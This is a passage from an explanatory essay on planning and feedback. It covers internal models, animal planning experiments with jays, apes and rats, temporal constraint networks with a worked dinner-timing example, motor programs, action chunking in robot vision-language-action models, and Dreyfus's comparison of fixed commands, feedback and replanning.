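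Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", planning by one general program for any subject. But the results concern the worst cases, and he accepts that a method without guarantees can be reasonable if it solves most problems efficiently and occasional failure is tolerable.

### Trying actions without taking them

In the grid example, the search covered 158 squares while the agent stood at (0,0). It could do so because it took the result of each move from a model. Nau (2025), in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, writes this kind of prediction as

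s′ = γ(s, a),

where s is a state, a an action, γ the model and s′ the state that the model predicts. The planner has everything on the right-hand side already, so it doesn't have to move anything or wait for a sensor.

A trial in the model therefore has no consequences in the world. A robot that explored the same 158 squares by driving would need at least 157 moves, and if one of the squares were a stairwell, it might fall and be unable to get back. The planner can send the imaginary robot down the stairs, reject that route and start again. Agneta Gulz (1991) points out in *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon* that an internal trial can always return to its starting point, which real behaviour may not allow. Several internal trials can also run at the same time.

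The planner can also consider actions in any order. It can work backwards from the goal, or choose the second step before the first, as STRIPS did with the boxes. When carrying out the plan, the robot has to reach box B before pushing it.

The planner also does not have to work at the moment of action. Its calculation uses no measurements from that moment, so it can run the night before or in another building. The result is a description that people can store, hand over or discard. In the heating example, the owners could leave a neighbour a note that reads "heating on at 14:00". If they cancelled their trip home, they could throw the note away, and the temperature of the house would not change.

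Unlike a planner, a bare feedback loop can't work out its commands in advance. Cruise control bases each correction on a new speed measurement, which it can't take until the car has responded to the last correction and to any hill or wind. The controller therefore can't compute its tenth command before its second, or any command before the drive begins.

We can work out the car's next few speeds on paper, but only by using a model of the car. The loop has this freedom only when someone adds a model to it, and even then we have predicted only one course of events. If we repeat the calculation with several gains and keep the one that works best, we are planning.

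A factory can design, store and sell a thermostat's switching rule long before anyone uses it, but the thermostat can't determine its commands until it measures the temperature. A planner can work out its commands in advance, as long as it has a model to use in place of the missing measurements.

The idea that thinking works this way is older than planning programs. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, described reasoning as a three-stage process. A person translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction or an action. Craik thought that machines could do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the tide does, though it looks nothing like the sea. Shipbuilders used a model in a tank to design the liner *Queen Mary*. Craik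 hypothesized that the nervous system is a device of the same kind. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

Craik saw no logical difference between a model and what it models, except that the model is cheaper, quicker or more convenient. If that's right, planning has no advantage when trying the options in the world is just as easy. Someone with three keys and one locked door should try the keys. But an engineer choosing among three bridge designs can't build each one and send a train over it, so the engineer needs a model.

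A plan made with a model can fail because the model can be wrong. Craik held that every working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. Suppose the wall on the grid extends one square higher than in the model, to y = 3, and the agent follows its plan without looking. It goes up three squares and right one, to (1,3). The wall then blocks its next three moves to the right. The last three moves take it down to (1,0), the same square where the distance-reducing rule left it, even though a ten-move route below the wall was open.

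The same thing happens if the model was right when the agent made the plan, but someone raised the wall afterward. If a gap opens at (2,0) instead, the plan still works, but it takes ten moves when four would do. In either case, the agent would have to look again and replan.

Nau adds that models often take a lot of work to write and correct, and that they depend on assumptions that may not hold in a new environment. One remedy is to change the environment to fit the model. In warehouses designed by Kiva Systems, now part of Amazon Robotics, robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor to find the right shelves. This makes their movements so predictable that the planning software can ignore how the robots carry them out, but few environments allow this much preparation.

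### What an animal needs in order to plan

An animal that plans must be able to represent things that are not in front of it. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, distinguishes cued representations from detached ones. A cued representation stands for something that is in the present situation or that a recent event has brought to mind. A cat that hears crunching in a closet and expects a mouse has a cued representation of the mouse. A detached representation needs no such trigger. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and returns to fish for termites. He argues that the chimpanzee must have had a detached representation of a stick and its use.

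A feedback loop can work with cued representations alone, because it responds to what it measures. So can some kinds of prediction, as when a cat runs to where a mouse is about to be. Gärdenfors argues that planning needs detached representations of the goal and of the actions, since otherwise the animal has no choice about what to do. He calls an animal's whole system of detached representations its "inner environment". The main advantage of an inner environment is that the animal can avoid dangerous trial and error, but only if the inner environment matches the outer one well enough. He gives the example of a monkey that imagines a branch where there is none and soon dies.

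It seems impossible to Gärdenfors to explain the termite fishing in any other way, but that is probably too strong. If fetching twigs had often led to food, a chimpanzee might have learned the whole sequence as a habit. Gulz proposes looking for behaviour that is new and flexible, though she grants that these signs are neither necessary nor sufficient for planning. In one of her examples, a chimpanzee wants to climb a tree with electric wires around it. It strips a long branch, fixes the base on the ground, leans the branch against the tree and climbs it like a ladder. If the chimpanzee had been using trial and error, we would expect some failed attempts first.

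Gulz describes a more systematic case, an experiment that the psychologist Emil Menzel published in 1973. People carried a chimpanzee around a field and let it watch an experimenter hide up to 18 pieces of food. Once free, it found nearly all of them. Its route had no detectable relation to the experimenter's and was almost as efficient as one it might have taken with all the food in view. Some sort of internal map is the more plausible explanation, since the chimpanzee can't have been repeating a journey it had already made.

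Gulz also asked what change would turn a creature that can't plan into one that can. She began with the hierarchy of feedback loops in Powers's perceptual control theory, where the targets are stored perceptions, such as the feel of a berry in the hand. In such a creature, activating a stored perception immediately sets off action to reproduce it. The creature can pursue subgoals, learn from its mistakes and try something else when an action fails. But it can't consider an action that it isn't already carrying out, so it can't evaluate and reject one in advance.

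Her remedy is a mechanism that Powers had suggested and called imagination. It works like a pair of switches. Normally a stored perception goes down to the lower loops as a target. In imagination it goes back up to the higher levels as if it had come from the senses, so a creature can recall "jumping into the tree" while its body stays still.

Gulz recognises that the switches alone would produce only daydreams. A planner must also test what it imagines against a goal, and its memories must reflect how the world works. She illustrates this with an invented "Berry-Creature" that is hungry and finds berries growing unusually high in a tree. It rejects three methods without trying them: its usual stick is too short, the higher branches are too thin to climb, and a stone would be hard to aim and might crush the berries. It then thinks of a longer stick from a bush down the slope and sets off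 to get one.

This argument is partly a matter of definition, because Gulz requires a planner to evaluate possible actions before it acts, and the creature she describes cannot do this. The argument adds that the missing part might be small, because the same memories and much of the same machinery can be used for both acting and planning, as long as something disconnects them from the muscles during planning.

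Because imagining and perceiving share machinery, they can interfere with each other. Gulz notes that people who are picturing something find a visual task harder than a listening task, while people who are imagining a sound find the listening task harder. A creature deep in planning may therefore miss things happening around it. In the story that opens Gulz's thesis, a woman walks along a beach thinking about a meeting at work and only later realises that she is cold.

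Gulz also distinguishes immediate planning, which serves a current need, from anticipatory planning, which serves a need the planner expects to have later. The Berry-Creature is already hungry, so its planning is immediate. Someone who is warm but collects firewood for a cold night is planning in anticipation. Immediate plans can also be long, since a hungry animal could plan a long journey to food.

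Gulz and Gärdenfors concluded that only humans plan in anticipation. In Gärdenfors's view, a squirrel that stores nuts for the winter isn't planning at all. If someone fills its stores, it goes on gathering until the urge passes. Gulz suggested a similar test, in which researchers change what an animal can expect about the future and see whether its preparations change too.

### Jays, apes and ravens

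Some birds of the crow family cache food, meaning they hide it and come back for it later. In 2007 Raby and colleagues published two experiments with scrub-jays that seemed to directly challenge the claim that only humans plan for future needs. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes both experiments.

In the first experiment, each jay had access to one of two compartments on six consecutive mornings. One compartment contained food for the first two hours of the day and the other did not. The birds could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening they could cache food in both compartments, for the only time in the experiment. They cached more in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast.

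In the second experiment, each compartment offered a different food for breakfast. The jays then preferred to store in each compartment the food it had lacked. Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reports that they buried peanuts where they had found kibble, and kibble where they had found peanuts.

One simpler explanation is that the jays learn from past success. A jay that finds a useful store may remember hiding it and do the same again, without thinking about the future. Amodio and colleagues note that this could explain other experiments in which jays stored a food that they had just eaten their fill of but would want later, because those birds had several chances to store and recover food. It can't explain the 2007 results, because those jays had only one chance to store food and so could not have learned from recovering it.

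The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a different explanation for those experiments. Jays may simply tend to store a food where they haven't found it before. This would spread their supplies and limit losses to a thief that raids only one kind of food. Field observations offer some support: American crows foraging at walnut trees carried nuts up to two kilometres away, and observers never saw them cache any near the trees. Critics therefore need both explanations to account for all the experiments, whereas planning alone would explain them all. But each explanation is plausible on its own, and a bird could easily behave in both ways.

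Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish planning from Shettleworth's explanation. Nine Eurasian jays visited one compartment a day for nine days. The compartments rotated in the order A, B, C, while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. Suppose the first day was A with peanuts. Compartment A then held peanuts on days 1 and 7 and macadamias on day 4, and would hold macadamias again on day 10 if the pattern continued. A bird that projected the pattern forward should store peanuts in A, while one that made up for past shortages should store macadamias there.

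An even spread across the compartments fitted the jays' behaviour best, both in this experiment and in a second one that contrasted food with no food. However, a jay had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day cycle to predict what would come next, which is far harder than learning that one compartment never has breakfast. The birds were also a different species from those in the 2007 study. The result supports neither explanation, but it doesn't overturn the earlier findings.

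Other evidence gives reason to doubt how much of the future jays represent. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, the birds stored food equally readily whether they would recover it after 1, 25 or 49 hours. They may have liked all three delays equally, or not represented the delay at all. Scrub-jays also have a strong urge to cache, and will hide stones if they have no food.

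Experiments with tools avoid some of these problems, because saving a tool is not part of an instinct to hoard food. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested bonobos and orangutans that had learned to get food from a device with a tool. The apes could choose between suitable and unsuitable tools, but then had to leave the room and wait. They took suitable tools with them and brought them back an hour later more often than chance would predict, and in a further experiment they did so after 14 hours. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results after delays of up to 17 hours in *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (2017).

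These experiments show that the animals prepared for a later event, but not that they planned for a later need. An ape that would like a grape now and will like one tomorrow has the same desire on both days, so its planning might still be immediate in Gulz's terms. The jay experiments that used a food the birds had just eaten their fill of were meant to answer this objection.

It's also possible that the apes and ravens didn't plan at all. A tool that has repeatedly led to food may become attractive in itself, and an animal may then take it and keep it as it would food. In *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated both studies with a model that learns in this way, and the model reproduced their main patterns. This shows that learned associations could be enough to produce the behavior, but it doesn't show that the animals relied on them. A stronger test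 would use an object that had never led to a reward but that an animal could work out would be useful.

### Sequences in the rat brain

Recordings from rats show more directly what happens before an animal moves. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains "place cells", each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. As the rat runs along a path, its place cells therefore fire one after another, and researchers can tell where the rat is from which cells are firing.

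The same cells sometimes fire in sequence when the rat isn't travelling the path. *Tracing the Roots of Cognition in Predictive Processing* reviews two forms of this activity. The first occurs while the rat sleeps or pauses. In bursts that last less than a second, the cells fire in the order of places along a path, either forwards or backwards, much faster than the rat could travel it. The second occurs as the rat moves, in a rhythm of 7 to 12 cycles per second. In each cycle, about four to six cells fire in order, often including cells for places the rat has not yet reached.

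Some of these sequences look very much like trying out alternatives in a model. A rat that has not yet learned well where the reward is in a T-shaped maze often stops at the junction and looks left and right several times. Johnson and Redish (2007) found that during these pauses the sequences ran ahead along the branches of the maze. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) found that when rats paused between journeys to known goals, the sequences tended to lead towards those goals and predicted where the rats would go.

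Repetition of memories is a simpler explanation for the fast replays, but it can't account for all the findings. Researchers first linked the replays to the storage of past experience, and a rat might replay a familiar path without evaluating it. However, *Tracing the Roots of Cognition in Predictive Processing* cites experiments in which replays joined parts of known paths into new ones, and others in which they covered places where the rat had seen a reward but had never been. Such sequences could supply what imagination in Gulz's sense needs, since the rat's brain combines stored material while the rat is doing something else or keeping still.

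It is less certain whether the rat uses them to choose. In *Hippocampal Replay Reflects Specific Past Experiences Rather Than a Plan for Subsequent Choice* (2021), Anna Gillespie and colleagues gave rats a task that encouraged replay just before a decision. The replays did not match the choice that followed. They favoured places where the rat had previously found rewards and places it had not visited recently, which fits maintaining memories better than planning. The study covered the fast replays during pauses, not the sequences that run ahead of a rat as it moves or hesitates at a junction, so both sets of findings may be right. A rat could use the replays to maintain its map and the other sequences to preview a corridor before entering it.

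## When a plan fixes the time of action

The STRIPS plan for two boxes orders the two pushes but gives no times, so the robot could take a minute or a week. The house-heating plan, however, would be useless without its starting time of 14:00. How much a plan specifies about time affects how much the agent still has to measure when it acts.

### Order, clock time and trigger

Some plans specify only the order of actions, as in "peel the potatoes, then boil them". Others give clock times, as in "start boiling at 18:10", or tie an action to a trigger, as in "serve seven minutes after the guest arrives".

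Sometimes a plan needs to fix only the order of actions. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* describes a test in which a subject must respond to seven items in the right order to earn a reward, and any error ends the trial. A subject guessing at random would succeed about once in 5,040 tries, but the correct sequence doesn't specify when to make each response.

Clock times help when several activities have to fit together. Two cooks who share an oven can compare their schedules, see whether their dishes will clash, and then work without watching each other. But a scheduled time stays the same if something else runs late, whereas an action triggered by an event shifts with that event. The cook decides on the seven minutes in advance and only has to measure when the guest arrives.

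A simple feedback loop doesn't fix the time of action in advance, because its timing depends on the error. Suppose a thermostat stores no start time and switches the heating on when the house cools to 19°C. If the house starts at 21°C, the heating comes on after two hours when the house cools by 1°C an hour, and after one hour on a colder night when it cools by 2°C an hour.

The rule "heat when the temperature falls to 19°C" is a trigger in a loose sense, but the thermostat can respond only to the quantity it controls, and it acts as soon as the error appears. A planner can choose any event as a trigger, and any delay after it. The event can be a guest's arrival, which isn't an error in the temperature of the food. The thermostat whose target changed at 14:00 followed a clock time, but that time came from outside the loop.

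### Networks of time constraints

Many plans fix times only loosely. A journey may take 30 to 40 minutes, and a meeting may start at any time between two and three. *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) introduced a standard way to check whether such requirements can all be met.

Their method gives each event a time point and limits the gap between pairs of time points. If John leaves home at X₁ and reaches work at X₂, a drive of 30 to 40 minutes becomes

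30 ≤ X₂ − X₁ ≤ 40.

Clock times fit the same form, because 7:10 is a gap of 10 minutes from a zero point at 7:00. If every constraint is a single interval, the result is a simple temporal network.

Dechter and colleagues illustrate the method with two commuters. John leaves home between 7:10 and 7:20 and either drives, which takes 30 to 40 minutes, or takes a bus, which takes at least 60. Fred either drives, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, or joins a carpool, which takes 40 to 50. Fred reaches work between 8:00 and 8:10. John reaches work 10 to 20 minutes after Fred leaves home.

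Could John have taken the bus and Fred the carpool? John would reach work at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred would have left home no earlier than 7:50. The carpool would then deliver Fred at 8:30 or later, which is at least 20 minutes too late. A program can find the same contradiction by adding up limits around a loop. If Fred leaves at X₃ and arrives at X₄, and X₀ is 7:00, the relevant limits are:

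- X₄ − X₀ ≤ 70 (Fred arrives by 8:10)
- X₃ − X₄ ≤ −40 (the carpool takes at least 40 minutes)
- X₂ − X₃ ≤ 20 (John arrives at most 20 minutes after Fred leaves)
- X₁ − X₂ ≤ −60 (the bus takes at least 60 minutes)
- X₀ − X₁ ≤ −10 (John leaves no earlier than 7:10)

The terms on the left cancel to 0 and the right side adds up to −20, so the limits require 0 ≤ −20, which is impossible. A simple temporal network has a solution if and only if no loop of limits has a negative sum, and standard shortest-path algorithms can check this in polynomial time. Choices such as "car or bus" make the general problem harder, because a program may have to check many combinations.

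If John drives and Fred takes the carpool, the story is consistent. The same algorithm then gives the full range of possible times: John arrives between 7:40 and 7:50, and Fred leaves between 7:20 and 7:30. It also gives the tightest limits on the gap between any two events. An agent that respects these limits can choose the times one by one, in any order, and always have a valid time left for each remaining event. But one choice may fix all the other times. If John leaves at 7:20, he must arrive at 7:50, and Fred must leave at 7:30 and arrive at 8:10.

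This way of planning leaves room for adjustment, but it assumes the agent can choose the time of every event. In practice, how long the drive takes depends on traffic. Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, extended the networks to include durations that the outside world determines. Consistency, which requires only that some set of times satisfies all the constraints, isn't enough for such networks because the actual durations may differ from those in that set. They replaced it with controllability, which concerns whether the agent can meet its requirements whatever the outside durations turn out to be.

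### Dinner for a guest who may be late

Suppose a guest will arrive 30 to 50 minutes from now, and the cook must serve a dish 5 to 10 minutes after that. If A is the arrival time and S the serving time, both in minutes from now, then

30 ≤ A ≤ 50 and 5 ≤ S − A ≤ 10.

As an ordinary simple temporal network, this is consistent because an arrival at 40 and a serving time of 47 satisfy both constraints. But the cook can't make the guest arrive at 40.

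A network is strongly controllable if one fixed schedule works for every possible outside duration. The dinner network is not, because the cook must serve at 55 or later if the guest arrives at 50, but by 40 if the guest arrives at 30. No fixed time meets both requirements because the arrival can vary by 20 minutes and the serving window is only 5 minutes wide. If the guest were certain to arrive between 38 and 42, the cook could decide in advance to serve at 47.

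A network is dynamically controllable if the agent can always choose when to act next based on what has already happened and still meet every requirement. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) describes this as a "just-in-time schedule". The dinner is dynamically controllable if the dish is ready to serve at any moment. The cook can use the trigger "serve seven minutes after the guest arrives", which means serving at 37 for the earliest arrival and 57 for the latest.

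Now suppose the dish needs 40 minutes in the oven and the cook must serve it as soon as it comes out. The cook has to start the oven 40 minutes before serving, which is 30 to 35 minutes before the guest arrives:

| Guest arrives at | Serve between | Start the oven between |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 and 40 | −5 and 0 |
| 35 | 40 and 45 | 0 and 5 |
| 40 | 45 and 50 | 5 and 10 |
| 45 | 50 and 55 | 10 and 15 |
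| 50 | 55 and 60 | 15 and 20 |

The trigger now fails because the cook must start the oven at least half an hour before the guest arrives. To be ready for the earliest arrival, the cook must start immediately. The dish then comes out at minute 40, which is right only if the guest arrives between minutes 30 and 35. If the guest arrives at minute 50, the dish is ready ten minutes before the guest arrives.

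A quicker oven would solve the problem only if it cooked the dish in 10 minutes or less, since the cook could then start when the doorbell rang. When cooking takes 40 minutes, watching the door more carefully doesn't help, and the cook needs advance information. If the guest sends a message exactly 30 minutes before arriving, the cook can put the dish in at once and serve it 10 minutes after the arrival, just in time. The same response works if the message means "I'll be there in 30 to 35 minutes", but with any wider range, the dish could miss the serving window.

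Researchers call a network weakly controllable if an agent that knew all the outside durations before starting would always have a suitable schedule. The oven version is weakly but not dynamically controllable. The cook could also change the problem by choosing a dish that keeps warm for 15 minutes. Starting the oven now would then work for every arrival time, and the cook would need to wait for the doorbell only before serving.

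Strong controllability is stricter than the cook usually needs, and weak controllability assumes information the cook rarely has. Dynamic controllability is therefore the most useful, but it was also the hardest to analyse. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001), in *Dynamic Control of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty*, proved that a program can check it efficiently, which they describe as unexpected. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* reports that later algorithms do this in time that grows at worst with the cube of the number of events. A planner can therefore find out before cooking starts whether reacting to events will be enough.

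### Movements that people prepare

A trigger works at dinner because a cook can notice a guest and react in well under ten minutes. Fast movements may leave no time to react. In "The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior" (1951), the psychologist Karl Lashley criticised the idea that a sequence of movements is a chain in which the sensation from each movement sets off the next. One of his arguments, as *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* explains, was that the gaps between movements in typing or playing an instrument are often too short for feedback from one to trigger the next.

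Lashley noted that a musician's fingers may make 16 strokes a second, or one about every 60 milliseconds. Someone who takes 200 milliseconds to react to what they see would make about three more strokes before they could start reacting to the first. Slips also suggest that people prepare later movements early. Lashley once typed "wrapid writing" for "rapid writing". The silent w of the second word came out before he had begun the first, so nothing he had just typed could have triggered it.

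The speed argument counts strongly against a chain of sensations in fast passages. It doesn't show that a pianist prepares a whole sonata in advance or plays without feedback. A pianist who hears that they are rushing can slow down in the next bar, even though they can't correct the note they have just played.

In 1968 the psychologist Steven Keele defined a motor program as a set of muscle commands that is structured before a movement sequence begins and that allows the whole sequence to be "carried out uninfluenced by peripheral feedback". A motor program is therefore an open-loop plan whose times are measured from the start of the movement. Franklin Henry and Donald Rogers had found in 1960 that people take longer to begin a movement with more parts, even when they already know which movement they will make. This fits the idea that they prepare several parts before starting. But Keele's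 definition requires only that the sequence could run without feedback, so a person with a motor program might still correct the movement when there is time.

Researchers can interfere with a movement after it has begun to test whether its timing was prepared in advance. In a fast arm movement, a burst of activity in the muscle that drives the arm is usually followed by a burst in the opposing muscle, which brakes it. If sensing the arm's movement triggered the second burst, blocking the arm should prevent that burst. In "Control of Fast Goal-Directed Arm Movements" (1979), Wadman and colleagues unexpectedly blocked the arm on some trials. For roughly the first tenth of a second, muscle activity was almost the same as in a free movement, and the braking muscle became active at about its usual time even though there was no movement to brake.

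This is good evidence that people set the timing of the early muscle bursts in advance. The snake's strike raised the same possibility, but here researchers recorded the commands directly. But the muscle activity began to change once feedback had time to take effect, and the blocked arm did not reach its target. The prepared pattern was therefore enough to start the movement on time, but not to compensate for the obstruction.

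"Manual Motor Performance in a Deafferented Man" (Rothwell and colleagues, 1982) describes a man who had lost the feeling in his limbs through nerve damage. He could still tap, move his fingers one at a time and draw shapes in the air with his eyes closed. He could also move his thumb accurately over different distances and at different speeds. These movements can't have depended on feeling the position of the hand.

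But his hands were of little use to him in daily life. He couldn't write with a pen, fasten his shirt buttons or hold a cup in one hand. Without watching, he couldn't keep a muscle contraction steady for more than a second or two, and he couldn't keep up long sequences of simple movements. Small errors presumably grew because nothing corrected them. He could still drive his old car but couldn't learn to drive a new one, which suggests that people also need feedback to build new motor programs.

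A movement plan can specify some moments in more detail than others. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) describes a model that sets a few key postures first and fills in the movement between them later, much as cartoonists draw key frames before the frames in between. A person reaching for a glass might choose the final grip early and work out the path afterwards.

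### Blocks of actions in robots

Keele's definition also fits action chunking, a common method in robotics. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network produces a block of future actions at once, and the robot executes them at fixed intervals. In the models from Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), a block contains 50 actions and covers one second, so the robot receives a new command every 20 milliseconds.

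Such a block is a short plan with exact times, even if the network produced it without comparing alternatives. The robot can switch to a new block before finishing the current one, so engineers distinguish the prediction horizon, the number of actions in a block, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before switching. Suppose a robot carries out 20 actions a second while its target moves along a belt at 5 centimetres a second. The target moves 3.75 centimetres if the robot carries out 15 actions before switching, but only 1.25 centimetres if it carries out 5.

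But switching more often can make the movement jerky. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm approaching an obstacle. The old block takes the arm above the obstacle, and the new block takes it below. If the robot changes blocks halfway, it needs a sudden acceleration unlike anything in its training. Averaging the two routes makes the jump smaller but may send the arm toward the obstacle.

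Delay makes this worse. On a mobile robot, Physical Intelligence measured 139 milliseconds, or almost seven ticks, between an observation and the resulting block. The robot can stop and wait, but the pauses slow it down and do not occur in the demonstrations the network learned from. If it keeps moving, the first several actions in the new block are out of date before the block arrives.

Black and colleagues designed a method called real-time chunking to deal with this. While the robot carries out the old block, the network computes a new one whose beginning has to agree with it. In their illustration, the new block has 16 actions and takes four ticks to compute. The robot will have carried out the old block's next four actions by then, so the method freezes them. The old block also covers the following seven ticks, where the new block follows it less and less closely, and the last five actions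 are entirely new. Their formula gives the old block's actions a weight of 1 for the four frozen actions, 0.71 for the fifth, 0.19 for the eighth and 0.01 for the eleventh.

The robot commits firmly to the next few moments and loosely to those after them. Black and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks and on six real tasks for a robot with two arms. The robot could light a match with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it made the same movements 20% faster than a robot that waited between blocks. Physical Intelligence also added up to 200 milliseconds of delay and found that the robot's rate of work did not change, whereas robots that waited between blocks slowed down considerably. Averaging old and new blocks didn't work at all with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay.

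Some of this gain comes from removing the pauses. When Physical Intelligence left the pauses out of the timing, the two methods often reached similar final scores. But real-time chunking still tended to make more progress early, which suggests that its smoother movement also reduced mistakes.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, varied the lengths separately for robots handling moving objects. In two simulations, the best prediction horizon was about one second (25 actions in one and 30 in the other). Longer blocks did worse because the object had moved in the meantime. On a real conveyor belt, a robot that stopped to compute after every 10 actions succeeded in 20% of trials, while methods that computed during the movement succeeded in 60% to 75%. Joining successive blocks smoothly also mattered. Real-time chunking did as well as another method that produced its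 first action much sooner, and the best results came from a method that fits successive blocks into a continuous curve.

More frequent switching did not always help, even without pauses. A version of the network trained for 1,000 steps did best when it switched after 5 actions, with 71% success, while a version trained for 5,000 steps did best when it switched after 15, with 67%. The second version barely moved during the first few actions of each block. If it switched too early, its input was almost unchanged, so it predicted the same slow start again. Its successful trials took 15.1 seconds when it switched after 5 actions, but 8.6 seconds when it switched after 15. With only 45 trials per setting, the difference between the two best scores means little, but the repeated slow start is a clear reason why a fresh measurement can fail to improve an action.

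Other researchers let the robot vary the execution horizon. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) describes a method that executes longer stretches of the plan when the robot moves freely and shorter ones when it grasps or places an object. *PACE* (2026) ends a stretch where the predicted movement slows down, and reports that no single length works well on every task. But the choice of signal matters. Li and colleagues tested a method that switches early when the network is uncertain, and it never beat the best fixed length. A network may be uncertain because two actions are equally good, in which case a new observation doesn't help. It may also be confident about an object that is about to move away, when a new observation is needed.

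It's still puzzling that robots ever benefit from executing many actions without checking new images, especially in simulations where computing takes no time. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that the main reason is poor memory. Many networks receive only the last one or two images, but the people demonstrating the tasks remember what they have been doing. Suppose a demonstrator pauses for a second before inserting a table leg. A network that receives only two images can't tell how long the robot has been pausing, so it may output another pause each time it gets new images. If the robot instead executes a longer block of actions, it completes the pause and inserts the leg.

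Zeng and colleagues tested this by changing the demonstrator. On four simulated tasks, networks that learned from people did best with blocks of intermediate length. Networks that learned from programs whose actions depended only on what the network could see did best at or near one action at a time. On the table-leg task, adding hidden pauses and repeated adjustments to the program's behaviour restored the advantage of longer blocks. A rival explanation is that longer blocks help because the network makes fewer decisions, so fewer small errors build up. This also had some effect, since with only 100 demonstrations even the network that learned from the simple program did best with four actions at a time. But from 200 demonstrations upward, more data changed the best length only slightly.

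They then gave the networks longer memories. With 1,000 demonstrations of the table-leg task, networks that received 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of trials. The best network with two images carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. Success rose only slightly with longer memory, but the best execution horizon became much shorter. The best horizon also shortened on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. Among the horizons tested, it fell from eight actions to two when the network's memory grew from two images to eight. The networks still predicted a whole block of actions each time, but they no longer benefited from carrying out as much of it before receiving new images.

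## Carrying out a plan while the world changes

Robots often benefit from action chunking because their memories are short, so we can't use results from robots to judge how much a measurement helps an agent that can use it well. Control theorists study this by comparing agents that have the same model and goal but use measurements differently.

### Three ways of using measurements

In *Dynamic Programming and the Calculus of Variations*, Stuart Dreyfus (1965) distinguished three schemes for controlling a system subject to chance. With fixed commands, the agent works out every command at the start and carries them all out whatever happens. With full feedback, it works out a rule that gives the best command for every state and time, taking into account that it will measure again later. With replanning, it measures at each step and works out the best fixed commands for the remaining time, as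 if it would get no more information. It then carries out only the first command before measuring again.

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line and wants to be at 0 after ten steps. Its position changes by

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k),

where u(k) is its command at step k and w(k) is a disturbance of +1 or −1, each equally likely. The cost is the square of the final position, so ending at 3 or −3 costs 9.

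If the agent fixes its commands at the start and they add up to c, it ends at c plus the sum of the ten disturbances. The expected cost is c² + 10, because each disturbance contributes 1 and the products of different disturbances average to zero. The best choice is c = 0, which the agent can achieve by doing nothing, with an expected cost of 10.

With full feedback, the agent can use the rule u(k) = −x(k), which cancels its displacement at every step. The last disturbance comes after the last command, so the agent can't cancel it. It ends at +1 or −1, and the cost is 1.

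A replanning agent at 3 with three commands left needs commands that add up to −3. It might plan −1, −1 and −1, carry out the first and measure again. No matter how it spreads the correction, the last command has to cancel all the remaining displacement, so the cost is again 1.

| Scheme | Commands | Expected cost with disturbances | Cost without disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands | All zero | 10 | 0 |
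| Full feedback | u(k) = −x(k) | 1 | 0 |
| Replanning | Remaining commands add up to −x(k) | 1 | 0 |

Without disturbances, all three schemes have a cost of 0, and the agent gains nothing by measuring. Feedback helps in this example only because the disturbances are uncertain. An agent that could foresee all ten could cancel each one with a fixed command and reach a cost of 0, which is lower than full feedback can achieve.

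The example also shows when a measurement is useful. An agent that measures only once, halfway through, has an expected cost of 5, one for each disturbance after the measurement. Measuring once just before the last command gives a cost of 1, as good as measuring at every step, but only because the last command can be any size. If each command has to be −1, 0 or 1, measuring at every step still gives a cost of 1, while doing nothing for nine steps and then measuring once gives an expected cost of about 6.1.

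Early (1970) proved in *Stochastic Optimal Control* that, for a broad class of systems, the best feedback rule never does worse than the best fixed commands, a fact he called "obvious but heretofore unproven". An agent that chooses the best command for each measurement does at least as well on average as one that must choose a single command for all of them, because it can always ignore what it measures. The proof applies only to the best feedback rule, so a poor rule can still do worse than fixed commands, as the cruise control did when it reacted too strongly to late readings.

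Replanning is easier to compute than full feedback, but it can miss the value of information that the agent will get later. Suppose a driver can reach a town in 45 minutes by motorway, or drive 10 minutes to a fork where two other roads lead there. One of these roads is clear and takes 20 minutes, and the other is jammed and takes 60. Each is equally likely to be the jammed one, and a sign at the fork shows which it is. A replanning driver would use the sign on reaching the fork, but plans at the start as if no more information would come, and so expects that route to take 10 + 40 = 50 minutes and chooses the motorway. A driver who takes the sign into account from the start expects 10 + 20 = 30 minutes and goes to the fork.

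Sometimes an agent must also act to learn. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a two-step problem in which the agent does not know how strongly its commands affect the system. In one case it did not even know the direction of the effect, so its best estimate was that a command would have no effect on average. A replanning agent therefore gave no command at first and learned nothing. Its average cost over 10,000 runs was 24.1. An agent that allowed for the value of learning did give a first command, and its cost was 18.7. The lowest cost they found for any first command was 17.6.

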